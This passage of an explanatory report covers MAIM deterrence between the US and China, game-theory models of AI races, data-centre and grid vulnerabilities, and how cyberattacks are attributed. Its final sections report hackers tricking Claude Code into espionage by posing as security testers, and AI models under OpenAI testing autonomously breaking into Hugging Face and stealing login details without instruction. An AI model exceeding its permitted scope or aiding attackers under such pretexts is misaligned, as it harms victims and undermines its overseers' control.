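The value of a delay depends mainly on the gap between the two countries. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If that were still the gap when a recursion began, a six-month delay could erase the American lead, and China might consider sabotage well worth the risk. Theft could have the same effect. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the paper counts stealing model weights as a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap.

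This makes sabotage more likely but does not make MAIM more stable. A country that uses sabotage to catch up has no reason to stop its own research, and its rival has strong reasons to repair the damage and retaliate. Both would keep racing, though more slowly and with more grievances against each other.

### Whether the threat would invite a war

The threat of retaliation may deter a state from sabotaging a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The United States could try to prevent sabotage by threatening massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its research progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed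 limits.

RAND researchers fear that MAIM would commit both countries to starting a war under conditions neither could define. They write that each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that a misreading could set off an attack at short notice.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this danger. They see a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as a form of self-defence. They accept that attacking a data centre now looks much graver than building one, but they expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930 but which governments came to accept. They also see sabotage as a substitute for outright war, which a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

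The last point is their strongest, because a government with no limited option may choose an unlimited one. But the change in attitudes they hope for could also make conflict more likely. If officials came to think of data centres as legitimate targets in peacetime, they would be quicker to attack them, including by mistake. Governments would also move more easily from hacking to bombing if they had announced that step in advance.

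The disagreement leads to opposite advice about security. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney adds that supporters of MAIM might even want data centres to have less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening inside and would be less tempted to use missiles. Mazarr instead recommends that the United States promise not to attack Chinese AI projects while dispersing, concealing and protecting its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

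In the inequality, hardening lowers s, which makes sabotage look less useful. It may also raise q, because a rival that sees a data centre being moved inside a mountain may wonder what its owner is planning. If hardening works against hackers but not against missiles, it removes the option least likely to start a war. Protection against both would avoid this problem, but it would take years to build, and during those years a worried rival would know that its chance to act was running out.

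The United States lacks a clear posture on the theft or sabotage of American AI, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes as a significant gap in US strategy. The paper recommends a detailed internal policy, mostly classified, and a shorter public statement that leaves some things vague. The responses it suggests, such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences, are much milder than the massive retaliation that Wildeford and Delaney discuss.

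### What the formal models add

Some researchers have tried to settle these arguments with game theory. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to human-level AI with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. Let I be the cost of launching it and D the damage from retaliation if it fails. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than V*, where

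V* = (I + (1 − π) · D) / π

Suppose an attacker loses 10 by striking and another 1,000 if the strike fails. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, the prize must be worth about 122 to justify it. If the chance is only 10%, the prize must be worth 9,100. This is why arsenals that can survive an attack make nuclear deterrence stable, since they make a first strike unlikely to succeed.

The model includes no such restraint on the AI race, because it assumes that the winner will dominate in every domain and the loser will be unable to retaliate. A country that holds back also suffers if the leader loses control of its AI. MAIM could be understood as an attempt to supply the missing restraint by imposing the penalty before the race ends. But the model's argument depends mostly on the assumption of total dominance, which is open to doubt. The loser could still retaliate if its nuclear forces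 survived, and Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect those forces even from a superintelligence.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Both economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI.

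*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. States would race mainly because they believe superintelligence would bring decisive military power. If they are right, rivals have a strong reason to attack before the race is over, and if they are wrong, winning is worth much less. Racing also leaves less time to make sure that people can control the superintelligence, so the winner may be unable to use it.

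They therefore regard the race as a trust dilemma, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) explains in summarising their argument. Some invented payoffs for one of the two countries show the difference:

| What the two countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

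In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by racing even if it is sure its rival will hold back. In the trust dilemma, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint because it risks war and loss of control over the AI, so a country races only if it fears its rival will. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* builds its own model, in which two states each choose to race or pause, and calculates how large the downsides of racing must be before a state is better off pausing.

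Root disagrees with Katzke and Futerman less than it seems. Their conclusions differ mainly because they attach different values to winning alone, and that value cannot be derived from a model. Even in the more hopeful version, each government must be confident that the other has stopped, so the problem of seeing inside a rival's laboratories remains.

### How likely it is, and what a crisis would change

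Delaney has roughly estimated how likely the forecast is to hold, taking the United States as the leader and China as the likely saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work roughly as predicted.

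The same figures imply a probability of about 17% that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). This is the outcome most likely to lead to war, though the United States might instead repair the damage and carry on. All these numbers are one researcher's judgement. Delaney notes that the steps affect each other, because China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to fight.

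For now, the beliefs that would justify sabotage do not seem widespread. Mazarr writes that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. American leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they think leaders who were convinced that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Clear evidence of an intelligence explosion would make that more likely.

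A crisis over Taiwan could make sabotage more attractive even if nobody's opinion of AI changed. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make such a crisis more likely to turn into war, partly because of Taiwan's chip plants. Delaney adds that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if fighting had already begun in Taiwan.

This follows from the inequality, which depends on how much sabotage adds to the chance of war. Early in a crisis it might add a lot, but once leaders think war is coming anyway, it adds very little. If a missile strike on a data centre raised the chance of war by only 0.1 instead of 0.5, the tipping point in the earlier table would fall from 0.67 to 0.13. A government that had never taken superintelligence very seriously might then decide that the strike was worth the risk.

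## What an attack on a data centre would do and whether it could be contained

Before sabotaging a rival's AI project, a government would want to know how long the damage would last and who else it would hurt. Engineers can answer part of this, but the public evidence is uneven because companies seldom publish their failures and security researchers withhold details of the attacks that worry them most.

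### What a data centre depends on

Some of a data centre's weak points are outside the site. Most of the water systems that supply the main clusters of American data centres belong to towns or rural cooperatives with few IT staff and outdated controls, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). In November 2023, Iranian hackers got into a controller at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff had to run the system by hand, which was possible only because the manual controls still worked.

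Operators of large data centres use management software to track power, cooling and spare capacity (Lee, 2025, *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*). The software helps a small team run a very large site, but an intruder who took it over might be able to disrupt much of the site at once.

Suppliers are a weakness both before and after an attack. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that drew on 21 experts, warns that someone could tamper with cables, cooling equipment or power systems before the owner installs them. After an attack, the owner needs suppliers for replacement parts. According to Perrigo in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, expects China to delay shipments of parts if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence.

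Insiders already have access to a data centre's buildings and computer systems. The American Security Project notes that no general federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres, although companies that host federal systems must meet stricter standards.

### Outages, broken machines and corrupted models

An attack could cause an outage that leaves the machines intact, damage them physically, or corrupt a training run so that they keep working normally on a flawed model. The times below are rough estimates, and those for corruption are largely guesswork.

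| Harm | Time to notice | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Seconds or minutes | Hours or days |
| Physical damage | Minutes, but longer to find everything that broke | Days or weeks with spare parts, and possibly a year or more without them |
| Corrupted training run | Hours if the sabotage is crude, but months or never if it is subtle | Days to months, depending on how much training the developer has to repeat |

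A saboteur who briefly switched off a data centre's machines would achieve little, because companies are used to outages. In 2021, network equipment failed in Amazon's main cloud region, in Northern Virginia, and the five-hour outage cost the company $34 million in revenue, according to Lee. AI developers also expect interruptions, so they regularly save copies of an unfinished model. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from hardware faults, but still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

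Physical damage could last much longer. Gladstone AI describes an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The public version of its report leaves out the method, so outsiders cannot check the claim, but the estimated downtime is consistent with the waits of a year or more for new transformers. Gladstone's researchers also heard of a failed attack on one component of an AI data centre. They say it would have closed the site for months if it had succeeded.

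It is harder to say how long a corrupted training run would go unnoticed. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research on "poisoning", or planting harmful examples in a model's training data. An attacker needs nearly the same number of examples however large the data set is, so collecting more data gives little protection.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's objection that developers would notice a drop in performance and return to an earlier copy is strongest against crude sabotage. A flaw that appeared only in rare circumstances might not affect test scores. An earlier copy is also useful only if the developer knows when the corruption began. If it began 60 days before anyone noticed, at a one-gigawatt site that costs $8.5 billion a year, the developer would have to discard about $1.4 billion of computing, or more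 if it could not establish the date and had to start again.

### Who else would suffer

The harm to bystanders would depend on what the site was for. Lee notes that companies are building many new training sites in remote areas, while sites that answer users' requests can be closer to cities. An attack on a remote campus that only trained models would delay its owner's next product but might not interrupt anyone else's work. An attack on a general cloud site could affect banks and hospitals within minutes. It could also affect the armed forces, since the Pentagon's cloud networks use the same commercial power and servers as industry, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025).

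Customers may not know which data centres they depend on. A service in one country may use a login system or database in another. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia region disrupted British banks, including Lloyds. An attack on an American data centre could therefore hurt people in countries that have no part in the dispute, and their governments might feel they had to respond.

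### When data centres leave the grid

A large data centre can also disturb the electricity grid if it suddenly stops drawing power. Grid operators have to keep supply and demand constantly in balance. They have long planned for the sudden loss of a big power station, but not for losing demand on the same scale.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment cut off the line and repeatedly tried to reconnect it. The voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds, never for longer than 66 milliseconds.

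NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains why such brief dips mattered. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability rules for the grid. Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over when the voltage dips, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some count the dips and, typically after three in a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at once and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts.

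The lost demand came from about 60 separate connections, none of which lost more than 85 megawatts, according to *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025). Nobody had coordinated the losses, but many of the connections' owners had installed equipment that reacted in the same way.

Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* compares the effect on the grid to a large nuclear plant starting up without warning, but the grid coped easily. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled within about four minutes, while operators brought the voltage back to normal. The data centres had backup power, so their customers had no outage either.

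A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when another line failed in Northern Virginia and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. In all, demand on the regional grid that PJM operates fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%. The rules allow PJM 30 minutes to restore the balance, and it did so within nine.

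An attack on a single site would probably not black out the region. Even New Carlisle, at about 1,000 megawatts, uses much less power than the grid lost that morning. But the second wave of disconnections is worrying because it shows how one group of data centres disconnecting can cause another to disconnect. Repeated swings in demand may also be more harmful than a single drop. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI have warned that power swings from AI computing can "cause physical damage" to the grid, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

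American regulators have been moving from advice to binding rules. In May 2026, NERC issued its third ever alert at the highest level, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), set out seven actions for grid companies, such as modelling how data centres respond to faults, but set no penalties for ignoring them.

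On 16 July, six days before the record disconnection, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) gave NERC until the end of the year to submit mandatory standards for computing sites (*Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)*, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November.

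The first standards will not solve the problem in Virginia. PJM expects national rules on "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance, only in 2027, and the first set may also miss some sites. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the draft applied to sites of 50 megawatts or more. The connections that dropped off in 2024 lost an average of about 25 megawatts each, but several of them may have belonged to the same campus, so the standards could cover more of the sites involved than that average suggests.

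### NotPetya and Viasat

The two best-documented cyberattacks whose effects spread beyond their targets were Russian attacks on Ukraine. The first, NotPetya, began in June 2017. Hackers from Russian military intelligence broke into the company behind an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes, and hid destructive code in the program's updates. The code copied itself from one computer to the next and scrambled the disks of the machines it reached. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their data.

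The infection could spread from a multinational's office in Ukraine to its offices in other countries. The code reached more than 60 countries, including Russia itself. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, the delivery company FedEx about $400 million and the Danish shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

Maersk had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took about ten days. It had many copies of the directory that controlled access to its network, but they were all connected to each other, and the malware wiped every copy except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline.

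On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers attacked Viasat, an American company that owned a satellite internet network used by Ukraine's armed forces. They got into the system that managed customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory, disabling tens of thousands of them across Europe.

Thousands of customers in France lost their internet connection. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems, but there is no reliable estimate of the total cost.

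NotPetya spread by itself, so the attackers could not know where it would stop. The Viasat attackers used a central system, which limited the damage to one network, but French and German customers shared that network with Ukrainians. A cloud data centre could be exposed to both kinds of attack, since it takes updates from outside suppliers and manages many customers through shared software. But large cloud companies are probably better defended than most of NotPetya's victims, and they work hard to keep customers' systems apart.

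### How far the harm could be contained

An attacker can avoid some of this with careful targeting, which is why Stuxnet did little harm outside Iran even though it infected computers in many countries. Such targeting takes scarce expertise. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have rarely had strategic effects mainly because human experts are in short supply, and expects AI to ease the shortage. This could make both careful and careless attacks easier.

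Defenders can limit the harm by keeping backups and moving work elsewhere. Important services can keep a second copy in another building or hundreds of miles away. The distant copy is safer because attacks can hit several sites in the same region. The Iranian strikes of March 2026 damaged three Amazon sites in two Gulf countries and caused regional outages. The American Security Project notes that the United States requires backup capacity for important federal cloud systems, but not for commercial AI data centres.

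Only about 1% of data-centre capacity is available for work displaced by an attack. Hospital records would need very little of that, but a training run that fills a gigawatt campus could move only if its owner had a comparable site and was willing to interrupt the work there. Building a second campus like it would cost roughly another $44 billion.

Moving work elsewhere would therefore protect the public better than it would protect AI training. It would reduce anger over harm to civilians but do much less to reassure a government that feared losing its lead in AI.

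To make the sites themselves harder to attack, IAPS recommends a security standard written for AI data centres, more research on protecting their hardware, and moving production of essential parts out of China. It wants governments to act soon because building protection into a new site is cheaper than adding it later.

The American Security Project proposes making AI data centres a separate category of critical infrastructure in the United States, with minimum security standards. It estimates that cyber and physical defences would add at least $2 billion in costs by 2030. The true figure may be much higher, because this estimate is less than a twentieth of the price of a single one-gigawatt site and the only source cited for it is a property adviser's guide to construction costs.

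A more drastic option is a small, purpose-built site for running models, with few outside connections, fixed software and tight limits on who can enter. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that engineers could build such a site with proven technology, but recommends it mainly for national security and emergency services because the restrictions make it unsuitable for general use. Building one would not protect the large campuses where companies train their models.

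A site that is well protected against theft may still stop working under attack. An opinion article in CyberScoop distinguishes keeping information secret, the usual priority in corporate security, from resilience, the ability to keep operating when systems are damaged. A company could guard its model weights very well but have no spare electrical transformer to replace one damaged in an attack.

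### How a government would read the damage

Engineers can estimate how many megawatts a country has lost and how long repairs will take, but not whether its leaders will see the loss as an accident, a warning or the start of a war. NotPetya disrupted hospitals, yet governments responded mainly with sanctions and criminal charges. Viasat's German customers lost service as Russia was invading Ukraine, and Germany did not treat this as an armed attack. Neither response shows what a government would do if it lost a data centre it considered essential to its military future.

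Leaders may also hear about an attack late or not at all. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the hacker had no link to a foreign government. That judgement may have been right, but officials had no chance to check it.

Even when the damage is obvious, a public explanation can take weeks or months. PJM and the local utility, Dominion, discussed their preliminary findings at a meeting 15 days after the July 2026 disconnection. NERC published its review of the 2024 event after six months. Both events began with ordinary equipment failures, and the utility's engineers probably suspected this within hours. But if 3,800 megawatts of data centres had disconnected from the grid during a confrontation over Taiwan, officials already expecting an attack might not have believed the engineers.

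## How attacks are attributed and what AI agents change

Once engineers have ruled out an ordinary fault, the victim's government has to attribute the attack, which means identifying the machines it came from, the people who were using them, and the authority those people answered to. Investigators can identify the machines correctly and still blame the wrong country.

### Machines, people and orders

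In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) compare attributing a cyberattack to investigating the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. Police seized the gunman, Gavrilo Princip, at the scene, but it was much harder to say whether he was acting for the Serbian state. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later anyway.

Investigators of a hack usually start with technical evidence. Logs on the victim's network record which outside computers sent the commands, and the malicious code may share passages with code from earlier attacks. But hackers rarely attack from their own computers. They rent servers under false names or work through computers they have hijacked in other countries. In 2019, British and American agencies reported that a Russian group called Turla was spying through servers and tools it had taken over from Iranian hackers, so anyone who traced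 only the servers would have blamed Iran.

Attackers reveal themselves through their habits, such as their working hours, the language of their notes, the tools they prefer and the nicknames they reuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a spying campaign in which one operator was a Russian speaker who called himself "JackPoterz". The company judged that his methods and targets, many of them in Ukraine, were consistent with Russian state espionage. This judgment is rightly cautious, because a hacker can choose targets that interest the Russian government without taking orders from it.

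The hardest part of attributing a cyberattack is proving who ordered it. In the early 2000s, hackers broke into American defence networks in a campaign called Titan Rain. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* notes that the hackers could have been Chinese civilians acting alone, or another country that had planted traces pointing to China.

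Secret intelligence provides the strongest evidence of who carried out an attack. According to Dutch press reports in 2018, the Netherlands' intelligence service had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group and could watch its members through a security camera in their building. A government that publishes such evidence loses the source, so it may be certain who attacked it and still fail to convince its allies. To collect the evidence, it also needs to be inside its rival's networks before the attack happens. Governments that want reliable attribution therefore have a reason to spy on each other, as Buchanan warns in his account of the cybersecurity dilemma.

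Rid and Buchanan see attribution as a matter of degree, rejecting the common view that investigators either solve a case or fail to. They argue that uncertainty tends to grow as the questions move from the technical to the political. Forensic evidence can establish how an intruder got in, but the motive is a hypothesis that analysts have to test against rival explanations.

The effort put into attribution also depends on the damage. Investigators can't examine every intrusion closely, so a company or government agency may barely look into one that broke nothing. This approach works poorly for pre-positioning, which does no damage until the attacker uses it. An operator that finds an intruder in its cooling controls might clean the system and move on, then have no record of an investigation to consult when the cooling fails a year later.

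Investigators may suspect someone because of intelligence or the political situation before technicians have found any evidence on the affected computers. This can help them catch an intruder early, but in a crisis it also means they start with a culprit in mind.

### How long it takes to name a culprit

The American government has taken anything from weeks to years to blame another state in public:

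| Attack | State blamed | Time from attack to public attribution by the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | North Korea | 25 days after the attack came to light |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Russia | 75 days |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russia | Nearly eight months |
| Olympic Destroyer, February 2018 | Russia | 32 months |

Identifying the attackers took less time than these delays suggest. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within a week. About two weeks after Olympic Destroyer, American officials told the *Washington Post* anonymously that Russia was behind it. The criminal indictment came after 32 months, and an indictment needs evidence that prosecutors can show a court. Governments also wait to agree on a statement with allies or to choose a convenient moment.

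Nobody can calculate how often public attributions are wrong, because governments publish little of their evidence and the accused nearly always deny responsibility. Some security researchers doubted the Sony attribution. Still, the formal accusations in the table have held up fairly well, and American prosecutors later charged named individuals over three of the four attacks. The clearest known mistakes are first guesses, such as the suspicion in 1998 that Iraq was behind attacks carried out by a few teenagers. The record is therefore reassuring about sanctions that a government imposes months later, but much less so about decisions that leaders have to make within days.

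### The forged clues in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a malicious program began to wipe the organisers' computers. The stadium's Wi-Fi failed, the official website went down and some spectators could not print their tickets. Technicians had the main systems running again by morning.

Researchers who examined the program, which they named Olympic Destroyer, found evidence pointing to several possible attackers. Part of it resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group. Other parts resembled tools used by Chinese hackers, and it spread somewhat like NotPetya. North Korea was an obvious suspect because the event was in South Korea. Russia had a motive too, since its athletes could not compete under their own flag after a doping scandal.

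The best clue pointed to North Korea. Programs built with Microsoft's programming tools contain a hidden record of those tools, and the record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from a Lazarus program. Igor Soumenkov, a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky, compared the record with the rest of the code and found that it listed older tools than the programmer had used. Somebody had copied it from the Lazarus program to make Olympic Destroyer look North Korean. The attack was a false flag, an operation disguised as the work of someone else.

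Soumenkov's discovery showed that a clue had been forged, but not who had forged it. Michael Matonis, an analyst at the American company FireEye, largely ignored the destructive program. He started with a malicious document that the hackers had emailed to Olympic targets, looked for other documents built in the same way, and traced the servers behind them. One web address linked the hackers to the 2016 hacking of American state election systems. In July 2018 American prosecutors attributed that operation to Russian military intelligence, and in 2020 they charged six of its officers over attacks that included Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya.

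A forger can copy another group's code into a program in an afternoon, but it is harder to disguise servers and working methods that a group has built up over several years. The deception failed because investigators traced these. That took months, however, and a false flag only has to last until the victim retaliates. A country that wanted the United States and China to weaken each other could damage an American data centre, leave Chinese traces in the code and achieve its aim even if investigators exposed it months later.

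### How a possible forgery changes the decision

The possibility that evidence was forged can affect a government's choice even when nothing was forged. Suppose someone wrecks the cooling at a large data centre. From what they know of each country's motives and abilities, officials think there is a 60% chance that country A did it, a 30% chance that country B did, and a 10% chance that somebody else did. Investigators then find code that A's hackers have used before. They estimate that they would find such a trace 60% of the time if A were guilty and 20% of the time if anyone else were.

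Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that A is guilty:

(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.44 ≈ 0.82

Now suppose an analyst points out that B has studied A's code and could have planted it. If the chance of finding the trace after an attack by B is 50% instead of 20%, the sum becomes:

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.53 ≈ 0.68

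Suppose also that hitting the wrong country would do three times as much harm as hitting the right one would do good. Retaliation is then worthwhile only if p, the probability of hitting the right country, satisfies p > 3 × (1 − p), or p > 0.75. The government would retaliate in the first case and hold back in the second, although its investigators found the same code in both. The decision changes once the investigators put the chance of finding the trace after an attack by B above one in three.

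The threshold depends on the response. If mistaken sanctions would do only as much harm as justified ones would do good, the threshold falls to 0.5, and a probability of 0.68 is enough. If a mistaken missile strike would do nine times as much harm as a justified one would do good, the threshold rises to 0.9, and even 0.82 is too low. A careful government should therefore lean towards milder responses when it is unsure who the culprit is.

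A crisis can remove this caution. If A is already threatening war, officials may start with a probability of 0.8 that A is responsible, which is above the 0.75 threshold for retaliation before anyone has examined the logs. Forensic work could then prevent retaliation only if it found evidence pointing away from A in time.

### Why better forensics can weaken deterrence

Attackers also respond to the risk of blame, whereas the example treats their behaviour as fixed. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model several potential attackers facing one defender. The defender sees an unreliable signal of who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party.

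When one attacker becomes more aggressive, it also becomes more "suspect", as Baliga and colleagues put it. Officials then suspect the others less, so the others have less to fear and attack more often. Suppose investigators find a trace that points to B, again with a likelihood of 0.6 if B is guilty and 0.2 otherwise. If officials had put B's chance of guilt at 0.3 beforehand, the trace raises it to 0.56, which is above the 0.5 threshold for sanctions. If A has been so aggressive that officials had put B's chance of guilt at only 0.15, the same trace raises it to 0.35 and B escapes punishment.

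A government that automatically blames its main rivals makes this worse. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always retaliated against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. During a confrontation over Taiwan, Washington would be inclined to blame China for almost any attack, which would give every other state with capable hackers an unusually good opportunity to attack without being blamed.

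Better technology does not always help. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2018) warned in an early version of *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* that better detection or identification could backfire. Two invented cases, both with the threshold of 0.75, show how.

In the first example, a government has detected ten attacks that look like A's work. A was responsible for eight of them, so the probability that A carried out any given one is 0.8, and the government retaliates each time. It then installs better sensors and detects ten more attacks that look the same, of which A carried out six. A is responsible for 14 of the 20 attacks, so the probability falls to 0.7. If the government cannot tell the clearer cases from the less clear ones, it should stop retaliating altogether, and A can attack without facing retaliation.

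In the second, the ten attacks are the same, but the government buys a forensic tool that proves A's guilt in five of them. A was also behind three of the other five, so the probability that A carried out any given one of those is 0.6. The government now retaliates only in the five proven cases. It no longer punishes anyone by mistake, but attacking becomes less risky for A, which gets away with three of its eight attacks, where before it got away with none.

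A government that knows more makes fewer mistakes, but both cases show that its threats may deter less as its evidence improves, unless it also changes its policy. Deterrence improves if the defender can commit in advance to a plan for retaliation, though Baliga and colleagues add that the plan should not call for more retaliation after every kind of signal. Because a threat is wasted on a state that will attack regardless, slides about the research published by NSI (2019) recommend concentrating on the adversaries who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive ones.

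The model is not based on data, and it assumes that attackers know roughly how suspicious they look. Real governments can also influence those beliefs. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) presents a later model in which a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by sending vague signals about its ability to retaliate, even when it cannot attribute attacks reliably.

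### When AI does the hacking

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI programming tool. A group of hackers had used it against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broken into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The hackers got it to help by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences.

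Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the group was working for the Chinese state, according to Fortune (2025). It did not publish its evidence. The claim may well be right, since Anthropic could see the accounts and everything their owners had typed, but outsiders cannot verify it.

Such a campaign leaves fewer of the traces that investigators rely on. The hackers mostly used free, publicly available tools, so there was little custom code to compare with earlier attacks. Their own habits were also less visible. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes checking the results and giving permission to continue. If the software works around the clock, investigators can learn little about a hacker's time zone from the hours of activity.

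Skill used to be a clue as well, because only a few governments could run many difficult intrusions at once. By September 2026 Anthropic had concluded that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation. A state spy, some criminals and a politically motivated hacker with stolen access to AI had each run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The Russian-speaking spies had also set up AI agents that rewrote their malware whenever security software recognised it, which makes it harder to link attacks by their code.

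In the earlier example, a trace that every suspect was equally likely to leave would keep A's probability at 0.6. AI also makes it harder to justify giving "somebody else" only 10%. Both changes should make governments less sure who attacked them, but with less evidence to go on, officials may rely more on their existing suspicions.

When hackers rent an AI model, the company that runs it becomes a new source of evidence. Anthropic could read the instructions behind the attacks, which investigators of an ordinary hack hardly ever see. Hackers can get around this by using somebody else's account, as criminals did for about three weeks in another of Anthropic's cases after stealing a victim's access key. They can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and run it on their own machines, where no company monitors its use.

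### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Two incidents in 2026 posed a stranger problem, because there was no human attacker to find. The first victim was Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. The attackers were AI models that OpenAI was testing for their ability to hack. OpenAI had not told them to attack Hugging Face and did not know that they had. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives most of the dates:

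| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11 to 13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own models are responsible |
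| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges this publicly |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous system that carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend, stealing login details and moving between groups of servers. As of 16 July, the company did not know which model the system used, or whether the attacker had rented or downloaded it. It reported the attack to the police.

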